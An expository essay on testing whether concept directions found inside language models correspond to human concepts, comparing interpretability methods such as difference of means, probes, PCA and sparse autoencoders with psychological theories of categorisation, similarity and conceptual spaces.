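# Testing whether concept directions in AI models match human conceptual structure

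## What a concept direction is and what a human match would mean

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work now describes a network by directions, which are vectors in the space of the network's internal states, each labeled with a human word. Researchers have reported directions for the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political leaning and the Golden Gate Bridge. Such labels suggest, but do not show, that the network sorts the world roughly as people do. A vector can be a useful axis for describing a network's activity without being a single unit in human thought or in the network's computation.

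### Activation space and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network consists of units, and each unit takes a numerical value, called its activity, for every input. A layer with d units therefore turns an input into d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own point, and d is large. It is 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and 8,192 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

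Most of the language-model studies take their readings from the residual stream of a transformer, the standard architecture for such models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its result back. The architecture gives no special role to the coordinates in which the numbers are stored, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. In trained models, however, some individual coordinates are special, an effect that Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Even so,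 a study that refers to "the" axes of the space has to explain where they come from.

To compare two directions u and v, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two directions drawn at random in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in size, so a near-zero cosine between "dangerous" and "wooden" is no evidence that the model has learned to keep the two apart, whereas a cosine of 0.4 would need an explanation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) caution in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that cosine similarity doesn't change when the space is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but can change when it is stretched along only some axes, so any claim about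 angles depends on the chosen geometry as well as the representation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the form that much current work assumes:

x = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here x is the network's state at one layer for one token, b is a constant offset, d_i is the direction for concept i, and f_i is a non-negative number measuring how much of that concept is present. A sentence about a wolf at a campsite would have large coefficients for "wolf", "outdoors" and "dangerous", and zeros for nearly everything else. The hypothesis allows the network to represent far more concepts than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Some directions must then overlap, so a reading of one concept picks up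 a little of others.

Early support came from word embeddings, tables that assign one vector to each word, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This pattern was well known but inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on the original kind of analogy test and below 30% on a larger one.

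Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which a network represents all its features as directions, from a weak version that covers only some features. The strong version has counterexamples. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature that failed the test. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim, and to state whether the claim concerns the formation of a representation (the feature can be decoded from the activations) or its use (the feature affects the model's output). A match with human concepts could hold for one and not the other.

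### Where directions come from

The simplest method is a difference of means. To get a direction for "dangerous", researchers average a model's activations for dangerous things and for safe things, then subtract the safe average from the dangerous one. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes this way, each the mean of the differences within ten pairs of antonyms such as good–bad and great–terrible. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then subtracted the average activation over all emotions from the average for each one. Averaging a set of differences only finds the vector with the smallest total squared distance to them, so if the dangerous examples also happen to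 be more dramatic or longer, the vector will point partly towards drama or length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes this contamination by co-occurring factors to superposition and finite data. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to remove it by taking out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, but they still expect some confounds to remain.

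A linear probe is a classifier with a weight vector w and a constant c, chosen so that w·x + c predicts a label from the activations x as accurately as possible on a given dataset. The vector that best predicts danger may not be the vector along which activations move when danger rises, because the probe's weights can also adjust to cancel a nuisance variable such as text length. Yao and colleagues make this difference precise. Changing coordinates by an invertible matrix A turns a displacement v into Av, but turns a probe w into the inverse transpose of A times w. Although both are stored as lists of d numbers, they are different kinds of object, and comparing them by cosine similarity assumes a geometry that the data did not supply.

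Probes have also shown that human labels can mislead. A small transformer learned the board game Othello from records of moves alone. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones in its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. The model encoded the board along an axis of "mine" and "yours" rather than the black and white that a human scorekeeper would have used.

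Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on, so that a few axes account for as much of the variance as possible. The method produces perpendicular directions whatever the data look like, but human concepts need not be perpendicular. People's ideas of danger and speed, for example, surely overlap. The largest source of variation in a body of text may also be something nobody would list among its concepts.

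Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that the equation x = b + Σ f_i d_i holds and try to solve for the coefficients and directions. An SAE computes coefficients f = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), where W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and τ is a function that sets most values to zero. It then rebuilds the state as W_d f + b_d. The columns of W_d are the dictionary of directions, and there are many more of them than dimensions. Each column, together with its activity, is a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. Yao and colleagues argue that accurate reconstruction alone would leave the axes undetermined, since one could mix the coefficients with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the dictionary, and rebuild x just as well. A penalty on each active coefficient removes that freedom except for reordering and changes of sign.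 The sparsity requirement therefore picks the axes, on the assumption that a network's concepts are numerous and seldom present together. Training returns a dictionary even if that assumption is wrong. Bolik and colleagues consider it unsettled how much the oddities of SAE latents come from the model and how much from the method.

All four procedures can therefore succeed on their own terms and deliver a convenient basis, a set of axes that averages, classifies, compresses or reconstructs well. The same is true of a fifth candidate, the network's individual neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things; Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,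 found that neurons in the MLP layers (the blocks of a transformer that process each token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. inneratom-ai (2026) disputes this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, after measuring 23 open models and finding that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number, about twentyfold larger in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. The dispute is over which units best describe the network. Settling it would give a better starting point for comparison with people, but none of these measurements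 involves asking people how they group or rank things.

### Supplied and discovered directions

Difference of means and probes usually yield supplied directions, for which the researcher names the concept in advance and chooses the examples. PCA and SAEs yield discovered directions, which an algorithm finds without concept labels and a person or another language model names afterwards.

The researcher chooses the concept behind a supplied direction, so its response to dangerous things is weak evidence about how the model organises them. The same method would also produce a direction for "dangerous or blue". In a space of 3,072 dimensions, any split of 360 words into two groups, even a random one, has a direction that separates the groups perfectly, provided that no word's vector is a linear combination of the others. The test must therefore check something the researcher didn't put in, such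 as whether the direction ranks new words by danger as people do, or whether the angle between separately built directions for "dangerous" and "fast" matches how closely people associate the two.

With discovered directions, the risk is instead that researchers misname them. Someone might see that many of the texts on which a latent is most active involve knives and cliffs, and label it "danger", when "sharp edges" or "crime fiction" might fit as well. The comparison therefore needs a human dimension that researchers measured independently and fixed before anyone looked at the latents. A supplied direction that does not predict human ratings may just be badly built, but if a large dictionary of discovered directions contains nothing close to danger, that is some reason to think that the model, or at least the method, divides things up differently than people do.

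### Four claims

"The model has a human-like concept of danger" can mean at least four things, ordered here from least to most demanding. A more demanding meaning doesn't strictly imply the less demanding ones. For example, a model could act on danger much as people do and still represent some kitchen utensils as similar in ways that people would find odd.

The readout claim is that a linear function can recover danger from the activations. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, some linear readout must keep its average error below a stated tolerance on a stated dataset. Failure on new examples refutes the claim, but those examples must be chosen carefully, because a readout that responds only to words like "knife" and "poison" would pass an easy test. Sofroniew and colleagues used a good control for their emotion directions, varying only the number of milligrams in a sentence about taking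 Tylenol for back pain, from safe to dangerous. The readings changed with the dose. A supposed "dangerous" direction whose readings stayed the same over that range would have failed, however strongly it responded to the word "danger". Even when true, the claim is modest, since a layer can contain information that no later computation uses.

The similarity claim is that things people find alike lie close together in the model. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,539 word triplets, for which people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to an anchor word. The model's choice was the word with the higher cosine to the anchor. At their best layers, many models agreed with the human majority about 80% of the time, close to the average person's 82%. Some misses were systematic. Given "cat", most people picked "meow" over "rat", but all the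 models without instruction training picked "rat". Testing the claim for danger would require triplets in which danger decides the answer, such as the anchor "cliff edge" with the options "wolf" and "garden wall". If people reliably pair the cliff with the wolf, and the model agrees with them no more often than chance, the claim fails for danger even if overall agreement is high. If the model does agree, that still doesn't show that its axes match human ones, because rotating the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged.

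The axis claim is that danger is one of the dimensions along which people organise things, and that one of the model's own axes corresponds to it. Supporting this claim requires showing that people treat danger as a dimension and that the model's axis is more than a by-product of the algorithm that found it. It would count against the claim if arbitrarily rotated axes fit the human ratings equally well, if only a blend of many latents reproduced the ratings, or if a second run of the same algorithm returned different axes. Even when two spaces are similar, their axes may differ. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's study, the first three principal components of the human survey and of the model directions spanned similar subspaces, but the individual components beyond the first did not line up well.

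The last claim, the use claim, is that the model uses the axis as people use the concept. Someone who believes a mushroom is dangerous will not eat it and will warn others against it, but the belief has no bearing on the mushroom's price. Researchers test this claim mainly by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs and observing the output. Kozlowski and Boutyline replace a state w with w + α|w|f, where f is the direction scaled to length one and α sets the strength. They used α = 0.33, which was enough to shift answers without making them incoherent. They steered only the tokens of the word being judged, so that steering could affect the answer only through the model's representation of that word. Steering "mushroom" towards "dangerous" should produce warnings. The claim fails if the advice stays the same, if the word "danger" appears more often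 but the recommendations do not change, or if the estimated price changes as much as the warnings do.

A successful push is limited evidence that the model uses that exact direction, because any vector that partly aligns with the direction it really uses will have some of the same effect. A useful second test is to remove the direction, so that no state has any component along it. Yao and colleagues, discussing a well-known study of how models refuse requests, note that the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of removing it depends only on the line it lies on. The study reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction, but neither result alone supports so strong a conclusion.

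## What theories of human concepts predict about directions

The claim that one of a model's axes matches a human dimension assumes that people organise things along dimensions, which psychologists have debated for decades. A concept might be a rule, an average, a stock of remembered cases, a set of features, a region in a space or part of an explanatory theory. Each view predicts something different about a direction labeled "bird" or "dangerous". Most of these theories are older than the networks, so researchers have to derive the predictions from the theories' formulas.

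### Definitions

On the classical theory, a concept is a list of features, each necessary and together sufficient for membership, as "unmarried" and "man" are for "bachelor". The philosophers Margolis and Laurence say the theory gives a single account of how concepts refer, how people categorise and how they learn concepts, but that few people hold it today.

A single direction in activation space can represent a definition. Suppose each of n defining features has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and an item's value along that direction is 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The values add up to n for members and to at most n − 1 for everything else, so a single threshold along the sum of the directions separates them exactly. If a network stored "bird" this way, the direction for "bird" would be a combination of the directions for its defining features, and all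 birds would have the same value along it, because every bird has all of those features.

People are quicker to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence that categories have better and worse members. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students judged 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but over bookends they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. This inconsistency is better evidence than the speed difference against the view that people categorize by definitions, because, as Piantadosi and colleagues note, people also show typicality effects for even numbers, which have a strict definition. A model whose "even number" direction gave 4 a higher reading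 than 3,218 might therefore still be applying the rule.

Mathematical concepts have definitions, so they are a natural test of whether directions combine as definitions do. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built difference-of-means vectors for 201 mathematical concepts in four open language models, using the method Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions, with activations read at the end of each text. A monoid is by definition a semigroup with an identity element, so its vector should be roughly a combination of the vectors for "semigroup" and "identity element". Across 14 such structures, the best linear combination of the component concepts' vectors accounted for about 20% of the structure's vector, while combinations of random concepts accounted for 12–17%. Gangloff also took 21 pairs of structures whose definitions differ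 by one requirement, such as having inverses. If adding a given requirement always changed the vector in the same way, pairs that add the same requirement would have nearly parallel difference vectors. The average cosine between these difference vectors was only 0.03–0.06, compared with 0.17 for vectors made from simple word counts of the same texts. The samples are small, but they provide little evidence that concept vectors combine as definitions do.

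### Prototypes

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues proposed that categories are graded and organised around their best examples. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) reports six experiments that tested whether the most prototypical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. When participants listed the attributes of items in a category, an item's typicality correlated strongly with how widely other members shared its attributes.

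This idea leads directly to a direction. Write each item as a vector x with a 1 for every attribute it has and a 0 for every attribute it lacks. The dot product of two such vectors counts the attributes they share. Averaged over all the members of a category with mean μ_A, the count is x·μ_A. Subtracting the same average for a contrasting category gives

family resemblance of x = x·(μ_A − μ_B)

which is the projection of x onto the difference of means. The method that interpretability researchers use because it is simple is therefore also what Rosch and Mervis's hypothesis would recommend, at least if the network's coordinates behave like attributes. Readings along "bird" should rise from penguin to goose to robin.

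In another version of the theory, the prototype is a point p, and typicality falls with distance from it. Choosing between two categories with prototypes p and q works the same way in both versions. An item x is closer to p when |x − p|² < |x − q|², which simplifies to 2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|², so the choice still depends only on the position of x along the direction p − q. The versions differ greatly on typicality, because a projection has no maximum. If the prototypical bird is at 1 on the axis and steering pushes a state to 3, the state is more typical than the prototype when measured by projection, but as atypical as a state at −1 when measured by distance. One could test which version is right by checking whether the items people find most typical are at the far end of the axis or somewhere in the middle.

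Experiments with artificial categories also supported prototypes. Participants learned to sort dot patterns or schematic faces, then classified the central pattern, which they had never seen, about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on. After several days, they had forgotten more about the training patterns than about the central one. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) reviewed these findings and argued that neither finding requires a stored prototype.

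### Remembered examples

In Medin and Schaffer's account, people keep only individual cases, and a new item calls up the cases that resemble it. The probability of putting item i into category J is

P(J | i) = Σ_{j in J} s(i, j) / Σ_k s(i, k)

where s is similarity and k runs over all the stored cases. The central pattern does well simply because it resembles many of them.

In Medin and Schaffer's model, the similarity of two items is the product of one number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, so a single large difference can outweigh any number of matches. Their example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in most respects but isn't counted as one. Under the product rule, an item also scores higher with one close match than with two middling ones. Suppose items vary on four dimensions and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. An item that differs from one stored case on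 one dimension and from another on three scores 0.3 + 0.3³ = 0.327. An item that differs from each case on two dimensions scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Both items share four feature values in total with the two cases, so a score that only added up matches, like the family-resemblance projection, would be the same for both. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, people's choices fitted the product rule better than additive rules.

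Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model puts this into a continuous space. The distance between two items is

d(i, j) = c Σ_m w_m |x_im − x_jm|

where w_m is the attention paid to dimension m and c is an overall sensitivity, and similarity is s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j)). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so, as *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains, this form of distance reproduces Medin and Schaffer's rule.

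Under exemplar theory, a category need not have a direction. Suppose items have two yes-or-no dimensions, category A contains (1,1) and (0,0), and category B contains (1,0) and (0,1). With a mismatch factor of 0.2, the item (1,1) has a total similarity of 1 + 0.04 to A and 0.4 to B, so the theory predicts that a person would choose A about 72% of the time. No direction w with constant c can separate the two categories. It would need w₁ + w₂ + c and c to be positive while w₁ + c and w₂ + c are negative, but both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. A deep network could still separate them by computing a new coordinate for whether the two values match, and a probe would then find a direction at a later layer. Finding a direction is therefore not evidence against exemplar theory. A better test would use new items that have equal readings along the direction but lie at different distances from familiar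 cases. If the model's answers differ between these items as people's do, something besides the direction is affecting them.

### Separable and integral dimensions

The attention weights in Nosofsky's formula make sense only if the space has particular axes to stretch. Suppose two items differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another. Adding the differences, as the formula does with equal weights, gives a "city-block" distance of 7, while the straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 5. Rotating the axes so that the whole difference lies along one of them leaves the Euclidean distance at 5 but reduces the city-block distance to 5. So if people's judgments follow the city-block rule, they have privileged axes, whereas any set of perpendicular axes describes Euclidean judgments equally well.

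Wendell Garner and Roger Shepard found that people can attend to some dimensions one at a time, such as the size and colour of a shape, but perceive others as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour patch. The first kind are called separable and the second integral. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (2026) describes three standard tests. When people group items freely, they match on a single dimension if the dimensions are separable and on overall resemblance if they are integral. When they sort quickly by one dimension while the other varies, the other interferes strongly if the dimensions are integral and hardly at all if they are separable. When both dimensions carry the same information, people often benefit if the dimensions are integral and gain little if they are separable. Pairs of dimensions fall on a continuum between integral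 and separable. *Bivariate Separable-Dimension Glyphs can Improve Visual Analysis of Holistic Features* (2017) gives an ordering by the visualisation researcher Colin Ware, which runs from red–green with yellow–blue, the most integral, through width with height and then colour with shape, to position with colour, the most separable.

The difference between integral and separable dimensions also affects how easily people learn categories. In *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) gave 288 participants the six category-learning problems that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins devised in 1961, in which eight items vary on three two-valued dimensions. Type II has the same both-or-neither structure as the example above, and the third dimension is irrelevant. In Types III, IV and V, all three dimensions matter. Earlier participants, who saw separable dimensions,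 found Type II easier than those three types, but participants who saw integral dimensions found it harder. An exemplar model predicts this reversal if people can ignore an irrelevant dimension only when they perceive it separately.

Slower sorting in these tests may come from how people decide as well as how they perceive, and *Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory* (2016) notes that the standard summary statistics for the sorting task cannot distinguish the two. Most studies also test dimensions in pairs, but two dimensions that seem separable as a pair may interfere once others vary too. This is a problem for extending the method to hundreds of concepts.

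The claim that a model's axes match human ones can be true or false only for separable attributes. If people attend to colour and shape separately, a model with one direction for each matches them better than a model with a rotated pair of axes. For brightness and saturation, which are integral, no rotation within the plane matches people better than another, so a test can only check whether the model has the right plane. It isn't obvious whether the concepts in interpretability papers are separable or integral. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, classed countries, people, colours and sounds as natural, integral stimuli, and regarded separable ones, such as figures that vary in colour and shape, as artificial. Having separate English words for "dangerous" and "fast" doesn't show that they are separate axes for people.

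### Feature sets and asymmetric similarity

Amos Tversky's main objection went further, to the idea that similarity is a distance at all. A distance δ must satisfy three axioms:

- minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0
- symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a)
- the triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c)

Tversky argued that human judgments can break all of them. To test symmetry, he used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two other groups rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the prominent country came second. The asymmetry also appeared in an experiment with briefly flashed block letters. People wrongly called two letters the same 17.1% of the time when the fixed standard contained all the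 lines of the other letter, as E contains those of F, and 12.4% of the time when the roles were reversed.

His alternative, the contrast model, treats objects as sets of features. If a has the set A and b the set B, then

s(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

where f measures how salient a set of features is, A∩B contains the shared features, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β.

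Suppose someone thinks of four features of North Korea and ten of China, with three in common. Let f count features, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 7 = 0.8. The similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 1 = −2.8. If the two countries are written as vectors of ones and zeros, their cosine is 3/(√4 × √10), or about 0.47, in either order. This symmetry holds for any vectors, because u·v = v·u and the product of their lengths doesn't depend on the order either.

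The same vectors also reveal what the cosine leaves out. When f counts features, f(A∩B) is a·b and f(A−B) is |a|² − a·b, so the contrast model becomes

s(a, b) = (θ + α + β) a·b − α|a|² − β|b|²

and the difference between the two orders is (α − β)(|b|² − |a|²). All the asymmetry comes from the lengths of the vectors, which the cosine divides out. A researcher who compares directions by cosine has therefore discarded the part of the representation that could have produced the asymmetry, and cannot conclude from a symmetric result that the model lacks it. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) builds a version of the contrast model that networks can be trained with, so asymmetric similarity is hardly beyond neural networks in general.

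Defenders of geometric models also reply that the stored similarities are symmetric and the asymmetry arises when people choose a response. Suppose the probability of answering b when given a is s(a, b)/Σ_k s(a, k), the same kind of ratio as in Medin and Schaffer's model. Let tiger and leopard have a similarity of 0.6 in both directions. If leopard's similarities to its other neighbours add up to 0.4, people will answer "tiger" to "leopard" with probability 0.6. If tiger has more neighbours, and its similarities to the others add up to 1.4, people will answer "leopard" to "tiger" with probability 0.3. Tversky reports an asymmetry in the same direction for word associations.

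The reply works well for word association, where many answers compete. It is less natural for the country ratings, where participants rated one pair at a time and it isn't clear what the competing answers would be. Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. Concepts could still be represented as vectors despite the asymmetry, but in tasks where order matters, the cosine alone can't serve as a measure of human similarity. Researchers would have to add a response rule and test it on the same data. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) provides an index of how consistent a set of judgments is with symmetry, which researchers could use to check in advance whether they need such a rule.

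The triangle inequality is harder to test. Tversky's example, adapted from William James, was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba (geography) and Cuba is similar to Russia (politics, in 1977), but Jamaica isn't at all similar to Russia. This is suggestive, but any set of ratings can satisfy the inequality if a large enough constant is added to every distance. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013) explains how Tversky and Itamar Gati avoided this problem by also assuming that distances along a line add up, so that d(x, z) = d(x, y) + d(y, z) when y lies between x and z. Under that assumption, people's judgments violated the inequality. A defender of metric models can drop the assumption and use a metric in which d(x, y) + d(y, z) is greater than d(x, z) even when y lies between x and z.

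Cosines obey a version of the triangle inequality, since the angle between x and z can't exceed the angle from x to y plus the angle from y to z. If x and y have a cosine of 0.9, and so do y and z, then x and z must have a cosine of at least 0.62. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) tested this on relations between words. People find "nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" a good analogy, and also "mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole", but not "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole". *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that 1,102 people took part in the study's asymmetry test. Their judgments were also asymmetric, and neither GloVe nor word2vec, a similar set of word vectors, could reproduce either violation. An older study by Griffiths and colleagues found the same failure in an earlier kind of word vector, using word associations as the human data.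 Both studies tested fixed vectors, one per word, compared by cosine. A language model computes a new vector for "mother" in each sentence, so it could in principle emphasise caring in one analogy and biological parenthood in the other.

People do shift their emphasis in that way. Tversky asked which country was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. A separate experiment is hard to explain with any single measure of closeness. Asked which of two pairs was more similar, 67% of people chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Asked which pair was more different, 70% of another group also chose West and East Germany. People seem to give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, and well-known countries have many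 shared features and many distinctive ones.

Tversky's feature sets look much like the active latents of a sparse autoencoder. If the resemblance is real, the contrast model applied to active latents should predict human similarity judgments better than the cosine between the full activations, particularly for pairs that people judge asymmetrically. Tversky's study of 12 vehicles provides a human benchmark for this test. He had 40 students list the vehicles' features and 48 others rate the similarity of every pair. Shared and distinctive features, weighted by how many people had mentioned them, correlated at 0.87 with the ratings.

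Category inclusion is a clearer case of asymmetry than similarity ratings, because every ring is a group but not every group is a ring. Gangloff tested whether concept vectors reflect this asymmetry, using 97 mathematical structures and 520 pairs in which one includes the other. A text about rings is also about groups, so it should score relatively high on the vector for groups, while a text about groups should score less high on the vector for rings. The expected pattern held for 54–59% of pairs across four models, and the confidence intervals all included the 50% expected by chance. The vectors did reflect how many steps apart two concepts are, but so did word counts, and the vectors' relation to distance disappeared once Gangloff controlled for word counts.

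### Regions in a conceptual space

Peter Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions of a space, rather than as axes or points. The space is a product of domains such as colour, size and taste, each with its own dimensions. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) formalises a concept as a convex subset, which means that if two points belong to it, so does every point on the line segment between them. For example, if two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. Gärdenfors supports convexity by pointing to how people divide up colour space and by arguing that convex regions are relatively easy to learn.

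A threshold along one direction always defines a convex region, so "dangerous" as a direction would satisfy the theory. "Lukewarm" needs an upper and a lower threshold on the same direction, and "bird" might need many thresholds on several directions. The region for "dangerous or blue" generally isn't convex. Suppose something counts as dangerous above 1 on one axis and as blue above 1 on another. Then (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2) both qualify, but the point halfway between them, (0.6, 0.6), does not. Convexity, unlike linear separation alone, gives a reason to think that "dangerous" is a natural concept and "dangerous or blue" an artificial one.

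Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured how convex class regions are in networks for images, speech, text, movement data and pictures of blood cells. For one score, they took pairs of inputs that a network put in the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations, and measured the share of these points that the network's remaining layers also put in that class. For another, which allows for curved spaces, they linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and measured the share of intermediate steps that stayed inside the class. Both scores were well above those for random labels, and training on the labels generally raised them. The networks also recognised classes better after that training if the classes' regions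 had been more convex before it, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, which leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained.

High scores are partly to be expected, because Tětková and colleagues prove that the regions in the last layer must be convex. A standard classifier picks the class k with the highest score w_k·x + b_k, so the region for k consists of all points where (w_k − w_j)·x + b_k − b_j is positive for every other class j. Each of these conditions defines a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is always convex. Only the scores from earlier layers therefore provide evidence. The regions in those layers were also defined by the network's own classifications. To match people, the network's bird region would have to contain the items that people place between two birds and also call birds.

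Even if every concept formed a convex region in a model's space, we could not tell from that which directions are its axes, because convex regions stay convex when the space is rotated or stretched along some of its dimensions. In Gärdenfors's theory, the axes come from the domains, and evidence for the domains has to come from people, for example from tests of which dimensions are integral.

### Explanatory theories and the vector proposal

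Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity can't explain why things belong to the same concept, because any two things share countless properties. On their view, people's theories of how the world works determine which properties matter. Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate the view with the concept of a parade. Whether a group of people is a parade depends on how many there are, why they have come and where they are going, and no fixed list of weighted features captures this.

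A wolf behind glass at a zoo looks like a wolf on a footpath, but only the wolf on the footpath is dangerous, because the glass stops the other one. If the theory view is right about people, a human-like "dangerous" direction must give different readings for the two wolves, and the difference must come from the model taking the glass into account. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test of this sort with their Tylenol control, which changed only the dose. As with the mushroom, steering should change only the inferences that depend on danger. On the theory view, a direction would only be where the results of a computation appear.

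Gangloff found a case where a model clearly computes whether an object fits a concept, but the standard concept vector doesn't capture the result. The integers under addition form an abelian group, meaning a group in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter. The symmetric group S₃ is a group but not an abelian one, yet the standard vector for "abelian group" gave texts about S₃ a higher score than texts about the integers. A linear probe trained on statements about other structures could still distinguish true statements from near misses like this one. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen near miss, was about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. A difference of means also did much better than the standard vector when it was built from questions such as "Is x an abelian group?" and read at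 the name of the object, reaching 0.82–0.89 on held-out objects in such questions. The standard vector's failure thus came from the texts used to build it and the position where the activations were read, rather than from the model.

Piantadosi and colleagues think that vectors can accommodate all these theories. Distances between vectors give typicality. Differences give analogies, as with "king" and "queen". For structured knowledge they turn to vector symbolic architectures, in which each symbol is a random vector with thousands of coordinates and multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate binds them together. The vector

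y = v_Virginia ⊙ v_Washington + v_Texas ⊙ v_Johnson

stores the birthplaces of two US presidents. Dividing y by v_Johnson returns v_Texas plus some noise.

This proposal gives little support to concept directions. If the coordinates are random choices of +1 and −1, then v_Texas ⊙ v_Johnson is nearly at right angles to v_Texas. A probe looking for a "Texas" direction in y would find almost nothing, although one division recovers Texas. A network could therefore represent every concept with vectors without having a readable direction for each. Piantadosi and colleagues make a similar point about axes, placing a concept's meaning in its relations to other vectors and in the operations on them, not in individual dimensions. They also leave unresolved a conflict between binding, which works best when the vectors are nearly at right angles, and typicality and similarity, which need related concepts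 to lie close together. They suggest using a different projection of the same vector for each task, in which case a match found in similarity judgments might not carry over to definitions or inferences.

The vector proposal is also the hardest to refute, because vectors with suitable operations can imitate any computation. The other theories make predictions that a network might not match. A mismatch would be evidence against the claim that the network organises a concept as the theory says people do, but not against the theory's account of people.

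| Theory | What to expect of a direction | Result that would refute the match |
|---|---|---|
| Classical definitions | A combination of the directions of the defining features, with equal readings for all members | The direction is no closer to its ingredients than to random concepts |
| Prototypes | Readings rise with typicality, or typicality peaks at a point on the axis | Typical and atypical members have the same readings and lie equally far from the average |
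| Remembered examples | Possibly no direction; closeness to known cases decides | Position along one direction predicts answers for new items, and closeness to known cases adds nothing |
| Separable dimensions | One particular axis for each attribute | Rotated axes predict human sorting and interference equally well |
| Feature contrast | One direction per feature, with vector length carrying salience | The model's comparisons are the same in both orders where people's differ |
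| Conceptual spaces | One or more thresholds that enclose a convex region | Items that lie between two members, and that people include, fall outside the region |
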